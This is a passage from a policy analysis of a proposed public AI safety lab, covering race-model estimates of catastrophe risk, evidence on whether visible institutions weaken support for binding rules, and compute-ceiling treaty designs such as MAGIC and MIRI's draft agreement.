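*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) then considers two countries, a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower initially gets about four fifths of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. The table shows each paper's results for rules that bind one party and for rules that bind all parties.

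| Who changes course | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| **Three labs** | |
| Nobody | 75.0% |
| One lab slows to the coordinated pace | 57% |
| Every lab spends 25% of its computing on safety but can still race | 53.6% |
| Every lab keeps to the coordinated pace, with 5% on safety | 5.8% |
| Every lab keeps to the coordinated pace, with 25% on safety | 4.1% |
| **Two countries** | |
| Nobody | 80% |
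| Leader alone obeys a monthly risk ceiling | 97% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues safety research | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months and continue safety research | 27% |
| Both pause for 36 months and continue safety research | 2.3% |

When one lab slows down, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. One lab's restraint therefore achieves 27 per cent of the reduction that the same restraint achieves when it binds everyone. Gan applies this to the voluntary White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. A trailing public lab doesn't limit the companies' speed either.

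A rule that binds only the leading country can backfire. When there is no rival, the monthly ceiling lowers the risk from the leader's own systems from 75 to 65 per cent. With a rival, it slows the leader late in the race, when systems are most dangerous, and the follower catches up with equally capable systems but less safety knowledge. But a 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the risk almost as much as a joint one, so the timing of a restriction matters as well as whom it binds. The figures for countries assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. If both countries instead continue development to the end, the risk is 79 per cent even with a joint pause of 24 months.

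### How far to trust the numbers

The 75 per cent starting point, the 18 months and the three companies come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offered the 75 per cent figure "for the sake of example". Gan added assumptions and adjusted κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing on capability research. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, then checked the output.

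When Gan starts from 25 per cent instead, coordination still reduces the risk, to 3.8 per cent, but the gain is much smaller. With a starting risk below about 12 per cent, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Those surveys don't assume a full-speed race, so their figures should be lower than the scenario's, but they show how much the result depends on an unusually dangerous starting point.

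The scenarios still help to estimate r. The AI Futures Project guessed that a cap on each company's assessed risk would reduce the risk from 75 per cent to about 40, which makes r about 47 per cent. Under Gan's common pace, r is 92 per cent. With a foreign rival, that pace would let the follower overtake. The best constant pace that keeps the lead gives a global risk of 57 per cent, compared with 80 per cent in an open race, so r is only 29 per cent. These three values are close to the three rows of the break-even table. Someone who expects an international agreement should therefore be more careful not to lower p than someone who expects one country to regulate alone.

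The race model also gives a rough estimate of s. Doubling every lab's safety share from 5 to 10 per cent cuts the racing risk by a tenth, from 75.0 to 67.5 per cent. Five per cent of a 200,000-processor cluster like Colossus is 10,000 processors, slightly fewer than the 11,400 that the EFAI's founding states are considering. If a public lab of that size did only safety research, and every company could use the findings as its own, it might double the safety effort behind each company's models and give a spillover of 10 per cent.

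That estimate is generous, because findings from older models would not fully apply to the newest ones. Computing in Gan's scenario also doubles every six months, so after 18 months the public lab would be an eighth as large relative to the companies as before. A duty on the companies could cover far more computing. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that moving computing from customers to safety, mostly early on, reduces the risk at a single regulated developer from 75 to 51 per cent.

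In Gan's model, racing labs also speed up when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the improvement. If this shrinks a public lab's 5 per cent spillover by 30 per cent, the break-even fall in p is just under 6 points instead of about 8. Fudenberg and Koh find the opposite reaction, because in their model faster safety progress lets firms advance further without danger and makes restraint more attractive. Both reactions are plausible, and neither paper tests them against real companies.

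Another of Gan's results suggests that the formula should not treat the rule and the spillover as separate. In the two-country model, suppose the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress and both countries' development runs to completion. In an open race, this lowers the global risk from 99 to 94 per cent. If the leader limits its capability research and uses a quarter of its computing for safety, the same adoption lowers the risk from 90 to 35 per cent, because safety knowledge has more time to build up. In the model, this knowledge flows from the leader to the follower, whereas knowledge from a trailing public lab would have to flow the other way. Even so, the result favours pairing a public lab with a rule, since safety research may reduce the risk much more when a rule slows development.

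Shared safety research could also help a pause agreement between rivals last longer. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats can catch up faster, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating eventually costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months, or after 25.5 months if both countries commit to equal safety research and can verify it. An international lab might supply that research, although Gan doesn't propose one.

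### Public entry into the race

Unlike the models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) considers a public lab. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes disaster less likely but slows progress. The paper shows that spreading a fixed pool of resources over more firms shifts it towards speed and raises the risk. It nevertheless lists "cautious public entry" among the policies that can improve welfare in some environments.

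The public lab's caution matters because a lab that raced like the others would add to the fragmentation. In Gan's race model, a fourth lab equal to the first three raises the risk from 75 to 81 per cent. A trailing lab would have much less effect. Under Gan's prize formula, a lab two years behind three equal leaders would win about 5 per cent of the time and would change the leaders' reward for speed by less than 1 per cent.

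## Whether visible institutions weaken support for binding rules

In the last section's worked example, a lab with a modest safety spillover did net harm if it lowered the chance of a binding rule by more than about 8 percentage points. Nobody has measured whether a public AI lab would lower that chance, or by how much. The available evidence comes from other fields, mainly environmental policy, cars and nuclear energy.

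### How the substitution effect would work

Suppose an incident makes voters demand action on AI risk. The government announces a visible response, such as an international institute with a director and a building. Newspapers and voters then move on to other problems because somebody appears to be dealing with this one. When a legislator later proposes a licence requirement, opponents say the institute needs time to finish its work.

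This sequence can break down at several points. Public attention to most problems fades anyway, so people may blame the institute for a decline that would have happened without it. The institute may even slow the decline by publishing findings that journalists can write about. Opponents who cite the institute change the outcome only if they persuade someone who would otherwise have supported the rule. Legislators who were always going to vote against the rule will use any available argument. If they cite the institute, they are using it as legitimacy cover, but that isn't evidence of a substitution effect.

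The political scientist Murray Edelman gave the classic account of public reassurance in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). He distinguished large, unorganised groups, which mostly want to feel protected, from small, organised groups, which want money, licences and favourable decisions. A government can satisfy both by giving the public a stern law and a new agency while giving the industry mild enforcement, and the public then stops pressing. Edelman thought that the most publicised laws often did the least to change who got what.

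This fits AI quite well, since a few companies track every clause of a bill while most voters can't judge whether a safety measure works. But Edelman's main examples were regulatory laws, such as those against monopolies. On his account, a licensing law that nobody enforces would be as good a symbol as a public lab. So anyone who uses his theory against the lab should ask the same questions about the rule they prefer.

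Unintended cover could arise through a process that the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt the departments and procedures outsiders expect because this brings legitimacy and funding. The daily work goes on more or less separately, and organisations discourage close inspection to hide this separation. Schools, for example, check teachers' qualifications far more carefully than what happens in lessons. A public AI lab could likewise have a safety division and an ethics board while most of its researchers worked on making models more capable.

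In *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (2020), Radoslav Dimitrov argues that governments sometimes deliberately design international bodies so that they can't produce policy. Such a body can hide the failure of a negotiation, or it can act as a decoy, taking the place of a stronger institution and relieving the pressure to create one. One of his examples is the United Nations Forum on Forests, which governments set up in 2000 after years of talks had failed to produce a forest treaty. Its members can discuss forests and make recommendations, but they can't make binding rules.

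A lab with thousands of processors and a good research staff would be empty only in the sense that it would not regulate anyone. This matters only if governments present it as a regulator. Dimitrov's theory therefore applies more to what ministers claim about the lab than to its scientific quality.

### Voluntary measures that forestall a law

Economists have modelled the same problem as a bargain. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett studied companies that clean up voluntarily so that the public won't campaign for a law. A stripped-down version of their reasoning needs three quantities. Let B be the value of the law to the public, F the cost of campaigning for it, and v the value of the voluntary measure. If a campaign is sure to succeed, people will start one only when

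B − v > F.

The companies can therefore prevent the campaign by offering v = B − F. If the law is worth 100 to the public and the campaign would cost it 30, a voluntary measure worth 70 is enough. The public is no worse off, because a successful campaign would also have left it with 70, and the companies gain by avoiding the stricter law. Maxwell and colleagues concluded that forestalling a law can be good for everyone. They also found that American companies cut toxic emissions more where membership of conservation groups was growing, which suggests that the threat of a law led to larger cuts.

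The result depends on people knowing what v is. If they believe a public AI lab is worth 70 when its real value is 5, they drop the campaign and end up with only 5. Safety research is particularly easy to overvalue because outsiders can't count the accidents it prevents. In the model, the companies pay for the voluntary measure, but taxpayers would pay for most versions of the lab, so the companies could get their delay for free.

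Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model a longer contest between a company, activists who can boycott it and a regulator. When a regulator is present, the company regulates itself to forestall public regulation. The published version finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. For a problem such as litter, a delay of a few years may be acceptable if the solution is cheaper. Delay is harder to justify when the systems the rule would cover are improving every few months. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* adds that the benefits of self-regulation may be smaller than those of government regulation and depend on companies making a genuine effort.

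### Experiments on support for regulation

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether voluntary measures weaken support for binding rules. In experiments, they told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes by companies. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

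This is more worrying than an ordinary opinion poll because the experiments included activists, who keep an issue alive after voters have lost interest, and officials, who draft the rules. However, the experiments concerned companies restraining themselves, which a public lab doesn't require them to do. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which has six signatories, matches the experiments much more closely than a public lab does.

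Experiments on "nudges" provide the clearest figures. A nudge changes people's choices without forbidding anything or costing them much, as when an electricity supplier puts customers on a renewable plan unless they opt out. In the first experiment, 201 people considered a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could only accept or reject the tax, while others could also choose a renewable-energy default. Support for the tax was 70 per cent among people offered only the tax and 55 per cent among those offered both measures, even though they were free to choose both.

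Later experiments varied the policies and the participants. The alumni in the table had attended a public policy school, and over half had held a job in which they influenced policy. Some gave their view of the tax before learning of the default, and others gave it afterwards.

| Participants and binding measure | Softer measure | Support without or before it | Support with or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
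| Public, carbon tax | Renewable-energy default | 70% | 55% |
| Public, carbon tax with its costs emphasised | Renewable-energy default | 45% | 26% |
| Public, carbon tax with its costs emphasised | Retirement-savings default | 44% | 44% |
| Policy alumni, carbon tax | Renewable-energy default | 76% | 59% |
| Policy alumni, larger social security tax | Retirement-savings default | 64% | 54% |

The retirement-savings default had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people weren't just avoiding having two policies at once. The softer measure had to address the same problem to reduce support. This suggests that a lab which ministers present as industrial policy is less likely to weaken support for safety rules than one they present as the answer to catastrophic risk. By the usual statistical standard, chance could explain both the fall in support from 72 to 63 per cent when the first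 experiment was repeated with about 400 people and the ten-point fall among alumni over social security.

Participants also overrated the default. In the first experiment they judged it about as effective as the tax, although the tax would have cut emissions far more. In a final experiment, support for the tax was 70 per cent among people who considered it first and 60 per cent among those who considered the default first. It was 72 per cent among those who considered the default first but also learned how little it would achieve. Support for the default hardly changed, at 79 per cent with this information and 82 per cent without it. A government that wants both a lab and a law can therefore probably be frank about what the lab won't do without losing much support for it.

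### When people feel that they have done enough

*Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy when sufficient progress is perceived* (Werfel, 2017) studied people's own efforts. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, the Japanese government asked households to save electricity. About four years later, Werfel surveyed some 12,000 people in Japan. Half read about the campaign and ticked off the energy-saving actions they had taken, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*. The rest either read the description without a checklist or read nothing about the campaign.

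Kubota (2017) reports in *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* that people given Werfel's checklist of individual actions were about 13 per cent less likely to support a higher carbon tax. Political ideology made no difference. Werfel later sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it the first time, and those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most. A checklist with a single very easy action had no effect.

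If the effect in that last result depends on a sense of sufficient progress, an obviously tiny institute may not reassure anyone. A lab with a billion-euro budget and heads of government at its launch is more likely to reassure voters, even if it trails the frontier by years, because they can see the budget and the ceremony but not the lag.

Other experiments make the effect look less general. *Moderating spillover* found that thinking about one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy and could increase it. Support fell only under particular conditions, such as when the policy was described as putting the costs on individuals rather than industry. However, Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute, surveyed 1,846 owners of small rural properties and found that a reminder about individual action did reduce support for climate policy in farming. Experiments on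 corporate practices have also found that when companies announce a practice, support for a law requiring it can rise, depending on people's politics, possibly because the announcement shows people that the problem is real and the solution is workable.

These exceptions matter for AI because the proposed rules would apply to a handful of companies. Few voters would have to change anything they do, at least at first. The rules could lose this political advantage if the companies persuade people that a compute limit would deprive them of cheaper medicine or their country's lead over China.

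### Geoengineering as a closer comparison

Research on solar geoengineering is in some ways a better parallel to a public AI lab. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight away, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere, but it would not remove greenhouse gases. Many people therefore fear a "moral hazard", in which news of a possible technical remedy makes the public less willing to cut emissions. This fear is close to the worry about the lab because it concerns publicly funded research into a remedy while the source of the danger stays in place.

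Experiments have mostly not found this effect. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, assigned 2,284 Americans to read about solar geoengineering, ordinary ways of cutting emissions, or racism. Everyone also read about abortion and gene editing, to hide the study's purpose. Participants could then donate money earned in the experiment to climate charities and click on links to climate petitions. They also reported their views on a carbon tax and their own plans to reduce emissions. Reading about geoengineering had no significant effect, and further tests gave evidence against an effect of any meaningful size.

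The earlier results that Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo review are mixed. Raimi and colleagues (2019) found that Americans who read about geoengineering became less supportive of cutting emissions, though how much less depended on how the text described the technology. Cherry and colleagues (2021) found more support for a carbon tax, Merk and colleagues (2015) found Germans more willing to pay for emission cuts, and Fairbrother (2016) found no effect on willingness to pay taxes. A test on Facebook that reached about 340,000 people found little sign of a change in either direction.

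In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, groups played a game in which members could pay to reduce a shared climate risk. On average, they spent more on reducing emissions when they could also deploy geoengineering. *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument* describes British focus groups that may help explain why. Several participants thought they would do more themselves if they saw government and industry investing in geoengineering. This reaction was strongest among climate change sceptics, perhaps because a drastic remedy convinced them that the problem was serious.

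This could explain why nudges and geoengineering have such different effects. A renewable-energy default sounds pleasant and complete, while spraying particles into the stratosphere sounds like an emergency measure. An AI lab could give either impression. It may raise public concern if its director says that staff are studying how AI might escape human control, but it may reassure people if a minister opens it with a speech about world-class innovation and trustworthy AI. No experiment has tested this with an AI lab, although one would be cheap to run.

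In *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker, who support geoengineering research, extend the argument from experiments to national policy, using Britain as their example. In 2009 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, recommended spending £100 million on geoengineering research. Parliament held an inquiry, and the government funded three solar geoengineering projects, which ended in 2014. British emissions still fell by over 30 per cent between 2009 and 2021, and in 2019 Britain made net zero emissions a legally binding target. Bodansky and Parker acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the research. They also accept that officials may react differently from the members of the public in experiments.

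The British geoengineering programme is a weaker precedent for AI than it looks, because it was small and Britain had already passed its main binding climate law, the Climate Change Act, in 2008. If anything, the British experience suggests adopting binding rules before the research programme grows.

### From survey answers to legislation

A fall in support for a rule needn't lower p, the chance that the rule passes, by the same amount. A drop from 70 to 55 per cent leaves a majority in favour, while an equal drop from 60 to 45 per cent does not. Passage also depends on how much voters care and on what the legislature's leaders want. The 15-point drop in the first nudge experiment therefore shouldn't be compared directly with the 8-point break-even figure.

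The experiments also last minutes, whereas a lab might run for decades. People could forget about the lab within a week, and then it would neither reassure nor alarm them when the legislature votes. Officials and ministers are probably the stronger reason to expect substitution, because they know that the lab exists and have to explain its cost. Malhotra and colleagues' results for officials fit this concern, as do the results for policy alumni.

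The evidence gives little reason to think that a lab would automatically weaken public support for AI rules. It gives more reason to worry about a lab that ministers describe as a solution, particularly if voters don't notice its cost and nobody tells them how little it can do. The size of the effect on legislation is still unknown, so historical evidence is also needed.

### The Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles

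President Bill Clinton announced the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles on 29 September 1993, with the heads of Chrysler, Ford and General Motors. Federal laboratories and the three companies hoped to develop a family car with up to three times the fuel economy of existing models, or about 80 miles per gallon (mpg), and to have production prototypes by 2004. The federal government spent over $1 billion on the work. In 2000 all three companies showed concept cars that got roughly 70 to 80 mpg, but none went on sale. The administration of George W. Bush replaced the partnership in January 2002 with FreedomCAR, a hydrogen-focused programme.

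The binding rules hardly changed in these years. American law required each manufacturer's new cars to average 27.5 mpg from the 1990 model year to 2010. In November 1995 Congress added a clause to the transport department's budget that barred the department from spending money on changing the standards, and renewed it every year until December 2001. The standard for light trucks, which include sport utility vehicles, stayed at 20.7 mpg from 1996 to 2004. Americans were buying more of these vehicles, and the average new vehicle used more fuel per mile in 2001 than in 1987.

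This looks like a clear example of cover. The companies that opposed stricter standards took part in a well-publicised research programme and received public help while they kept selling ordinary cars. Clinton had campaigned in 1992 for a standard of 40 mpg by 2000, but his administration dropped that promise and offered the partnership instead. This gave the administration something to announce in place of a rule, so a substitution effect inside the White House is plausible.

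The partnership is much harder to blame for the freeze in Congress. Senator Richard Bryan's bill to raise fuel economy by 40 per cent failed in September 1990, three years before the partnership existed. It won 57 of the 60 votes it needed to overcome a filibuster. The freeze came a year after Republicans, many of whom had promised to cut regulation, won control of both houses in November 1994. Petrol was cheap, and the carmakers and their unions had lobbied against higher standards for years.

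The administration had not completely given up on rules either. In April 1994, seven months after the partnership was launched, the transport department began work on new standards for light trucks, which Congress's budget clause then stopped. If the partnership had already removed the pressure for rules, opponents would have had less need for a ban.

In September 1999 a Senate proposal to oppose the freeze won 40 votes, 17 fewer than Bryan's bill had won in 1990. The partnership might explain some of the drop, but the two votes were on different questions, and the 1990 vote came just after Iraq had invaded Kuwait and oil prices had jumped. It is reasonable to conclude that the partnership made it easier for Clinton to abandon his promise, but that the freeze would probably have happened anyway.

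The timing of the freeze's end fits this reading. Congress let it lapse a few weeks before the government cancelled the partnership, and the department then raised the truck standard to 22.2 mpg for 2007. A change in the politics of oil and cars was enough to end the freeze while the research programme was still running.

The partnership also shows that public research can succeed technically without changing what companies sell. Toyota, which was not a member, began selling its Prius hybrid in Japan in December 1997, more than two years before the American concept cars appeared. The American companies had learned how to build efficient cars, but they had no obligation to build them and, because petrol was cheap, there was little demand. Companies could likewise ignore a safety method from a public AI lab if using it delayed a product.

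### Atoms for Peace and the early IAEA

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that governments contribute uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would make it available for medicine, farming and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. The pool of material stayed small, but the agency helped countries with peaceful nuclear technology and began to check that they didn't divert it to weapons.

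Less than six weeks before the speech, Eisenhower had approved a military strategy that relied more heavily on nuclear weapons. The American stockpile then grew faster than at any other time.

| Year | American nuclear warheads |
|---|---|
| 1953, Atoms for Peace speech | 1,169 |
| 1957, IAEA opens | 5,543 |
| 1960 | 18,638 |
| 1967, peak | 31,255 |

In 1960, a critic could have raised all the same objections to the International Atomic Energy Agency that are now raised to a public AI lab. The agency had no authority over nuclear arsenals, which were the main source of danger. It could inspect only where states agreed, and its first safeguards, in 1959, covered three tonnes of uranium for a Japanese research reactor. President Eisenhower could point to his Atoms for Peace initiative while the American nuclear stockpile grew sixteenfold.

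But the agency probably did not prevent a binding limit on those arsenals. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy, had already failed in 1946 because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspection or on who would disarm first. Their relations in 1953 gave little hope of a better result. In the break-even formula, p was already close to zero, so the agency could not have lowered it much. Cover of this kind is distasteful but has little effect on the risk.

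The IAEA later gained much more authority from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970 and required members without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's safeguards on all their nuclear material. Fear that more countries would get nuclear weapons, especially after China's first test in 1964, did more to bring about the treaty than anything the agency had done. But the drafters could rely on an existing inspectorate with staff, procedures and ten years' practice, and the agency's statute already provided for inspectors with wide access in states that agreed to them. This is the strongest historical support for treating a weak institution as a first step, and most proposals for an "IAEA for AI" refer to the later agency.

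However, the precedent has a serious gap because the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) kept their weapons outside the inspections. The agency gained power over countries that didn't have the most dangerous technology. An international AI lab could similarly end up with real power to regulate universities, small companies and countries behind the frontier, while the leading developers stayed exempt and most of the risk remained.

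Sharing peaceful nuclear technology also helped India carry out its 1974 nuclear test. Canada had supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water. A public AI lab that published methods for building more capable models could cause a similar problem.

### Frazier's case for putting research first

Kevin Frazier's 2024 argument for an international research body is partly a reply to calls for immediate rules. He thinks governments should have started with research instead. In the cycle he proposes, legislators fund research into the questions that remain after each round of rules. Without continuous research, he argues, AI laws may become outdated or even change the technology for the worse.

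His main example is car safety. For decades, regulators learned about dangers from accident reports that often left out the cause or severity of a crash. Insurers eventually set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which developed crash tests with published methods. Regulators could then use the results in new standards, and manufacturers had to design for the tests. The institute's core testing staff has fewer than ten research engineers and scientists. The example suggests that a small expert body can improve rules considerably if it has access to the products.

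Frazier wants the AI body to be international because risk research needs money, expertise and independence. He compares the billions that Meta planned to spend on computing with the $140 million that the American government had divided among six AI research projects. Experts are spread across many countries, and a single national lab would compete with companies for a small share of them. National programmes also tend to have commercial or strategic aims. The proposed National AI Research Resource, for example, would have served about 19,000 American users, and the task force that designed it wanted to preserve American dominance in AI. Researchers whose budget depends on that aim may hesitate to publish unfavourable findings.

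Frazier doubts that a "CERN for AI" would work in practice, so his paper, *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, helps supporters of the idea less than its title might suggest. He prefers a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which periodically brings experts together to assess existing research. Such a body would need less money and suit a field whose researchers work in many places.

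His argument depends on the belief that regulation of a new technology is inevitable, because widespread use reveals its dangers, but that research into those dangers is not inevitable. If that is right, a lab or panel can't prevent a rule and will mainly affect how good the rule is. Cars are a fair example, since each crash harmed a limited number of people and legislators could learn from the accumulated evidence. The argument, like Winter and Bullock's strategy, works badly if the first clear sign of danger is a catastrophe.

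The IPCC's record is mixed. Governments founded it in 1988, and in 1992, two years after its first report, they agreed a climate convention with no binding emission cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for richer countries, but it only came into force in 2005, and global carbon dioxide emissions are now more than 50% higher than in 1990. The panel almost certainly helped create support for climate rules, which is evidence against the substitution effect. Its record also shows that effective limits can take a long time to follow agreed findings.

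### Signs that separate cover from a first step

What governments say when they launch the lab is the easiest evidence to check. A minister who also wants a law can explain that the lab has no power over private developers and that its research won't be enough. A minister who presents the lab as the government's answer to catastrophic AI risk, without mentioning binding rules, is providing cover for unconstrained private development.

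The founding text matters more in the long run. The IAEA's statute contained inspection powers that a later treaty could extend to whole countries, while the Forum on Forests had no comparable powers. Useful provisions for a public AI lab would include authority to test private models when a national law or treaty allows it, and a duty to send findings to legislatures by fixed dates. A promise to "inform policy" is much weaker, because nobody can show that the lab has broken it.

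Tracking any rule that was under discussion before the lab opened would also be useful. If the government withdraws a bill, postpones it until the lab reports or cuts the regulator's budget to pay for researchers, substitution becomes a likely explanation. Comparing member countries with similar countries that stayed out would help rule out a general change in political mood. The freeze on fuel economy standards shows why this comparison is necessary, because the partnership and the absence of new rules had partly separate causes.

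Parliamentary debates can provide better evidence than summit speeches. If several legislators who supported a binding rule before the lab existed now say they want to wait for its results, the lab has probably changed votes. A long-standing opponent who says the same thing has only adopted a new argument. Lobbying records can provide similar evidence, although a company that supports the lab and opposes a licence requirement may sincerely think research is more useful.

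Finally, the lab should publish information that could embarrass it, such as how far its best system trails the frontier, which companies have adopted its safety methods, and which have refused it access. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that an organisation that depends on its reputation will avoid such measurements. A lab meant to lead to binding rules has a reason to publish them, because a list of refusals is the best argument for requiring companies to grant access.

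These signs should be judged by a deadline. The IAEA had been open for almost thirteen years when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, so an early verdict on the agency would have been too harsh. AI developers replace their best models within months, so legislators can't reasonably wait that long. Two years would be enough for a lab to produce tests and for a government to publish a draft rule that uses them. If the government has no draft by then and still cites the lab when anyone asks for one, the lab is serving as cover.

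## Compute limits and exclusive development

The strictest rule a government could draft alongside a public lab is a compute limit, which would either reserve training above a ceiling for the lab or ban it for everyone. The ceilings in designs published since 2023 differ by a factor of a thousand, enough to determine whether the rule removes the cover problem.

### The MAGIC proposal

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single international facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They think auditing a system after a company has built it is too late, because it could become dangerous during training. They argue that overseers must be able to stop a training run, and that such close oversight requires putting all the work in one place.

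The proposal sets two compute thresholds for training runs. Above the lower "Frontier Threshold", national authorities would monitor runs closely and audit developers regularly. Above the higher "Horizon Threshold", governments would prohibit runs by default, and only MAGIC could conduct them. The paper suggests 10²⁴ FLOP for the higher threshold and gives no number for the lower one. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a companion paper that calls MAGIC a "CERN for AI", describes 10²⁴ FLOP as roughly the size of ChatGPT.

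Enforcement would begin with cloud companies, which member states would order to block any training run above the ceiling. Hausenloy and colleagues say this needs no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' training runs. That is less convincing for developers such as xAI that build their own clusters. Members would later keep a directory of advanced chips. They would also stop exporting the chips, their designs and the machines that make them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

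MAGIC would start with models about as capable as the best existing ones, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, and try to build versions whose behaviour researchers could understand and limit. It would move to stronger models only after showing that the current ones were safe. The paper concedes that safer designs may be weaker and would lose in open competition, which is its main reason for proposing a ban. MAGIC would also vet its research before sharing it, even with member states, because a leaked technique that gets the same ability out of a smaller model could make the largest existing models much stronger.

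Under MAGIC's severe security rules, computers would have no connection to the internet, and staff would work in separate groups and undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". Anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison, and researchers who left could not join a similar project. These conditions would put off some applicants, although MAGIC could offer them the chance to work on the strongest systems anywhere, which no trailing lab can.

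Any country could join the treaty, but only a selected group of researchers would work at MAGIC. Members would share its scientific results, starting with narrow systems for tasks such as finding medicines. If general systems later proved safe, members would also share the income from them. The paper compares this with the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out ozone-damaging chemicals. The comparison is a little optimistic, because industry had substitutes for those chemicals and nobody yet has a safe substitute for the models that MAGIC would forbid. Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss political feasibility, except to suggest that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans.

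### Later designs

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research organisation Forethought, bases its proposal on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would found the project with eight allies, including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which are essential to making advanced chips. Developers in member countries would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, and would have to accept supervision to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research.

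The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its training runs might be three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Forethought's note says that this would bring AGI sooner, but that it would be worth it to gain a lead large enough for the project to pause for a few months at dangerous moments.

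By contrast, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, want to halt progress towards superintelligence for as long as safety requires, possibly decades. The draft agreement in their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would forbid anyone to train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. A technical body could make exceptions for safety evaluations, medical technology or self-driving vehicles, but no public lab would have a standing right to exceed the ceiling. The paper mentions a globally monitored development project only as a possible condition for lifting the ban.

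*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes the same ceiling. The draft does not mention MAGIC's exemption, but it provides for an agency to enforce the ceiling and study how to control powerful systems. The agency could lift the ceiling if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

| Design | Oversight starts at | Ceiling | Who may cross the ceiling |
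|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Number left open | 10²⁴ FLOP | MAGIC |
| Miotti, treaty draft | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody, until the agency lifts it |
| Forethought | No lower threshold | 10²⁷ FLOP | The project, and others with its approval |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody, apart from approved exceptions |

### What a ceiling does to the lag

The 100 million GPU-hours that the EFAI's founding states are considering would give a lab about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. The next table shows how long the lab, using all its processors on the training, would need to match the largest new model a company could legally train.

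| Ceiling on private training | Ceiling as a share of the lab's yearly computing | Time for the lab to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.7% | 2.5 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 7% | 25 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69% | 8 months |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 350% | 3.5 years |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 690% | 7 years |

Under a legal ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, even this modest lab would have more computing than it needed to keep up, so it would no longer lag. Premise 3 would also be false, because the companies could no longer train at the frontier. A minister who cited the lab would be citing part of a policy that also restricted the companies.

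Under a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, companies could still train new models using between 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the ceiling, a range that a lab of this size could not match within a year. Grok 4 falls inside that range, so the ceiling would not have stopped it. If most of the danger lay in this range, the ceiling would make the cover problem worse, because the government could cite a law as well as a lab. Forethought avoids this by giving its project far more computing than any company has. Its ceiling makes sense for a project of that size but would be a poor choice for a lab like the EFAI.

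Computing explains only part of the lag, because companies also know training methods that they don't publish. A lab exempt from the compute ceiling can make up for this by using more computing. With 144 times the permitted amount, it could match a company's best legal model even if its own methods were 144 times less efficient. If no one were exempt, the company with the better methods would stay ahead, and the lab would need access to those methods to catch up.

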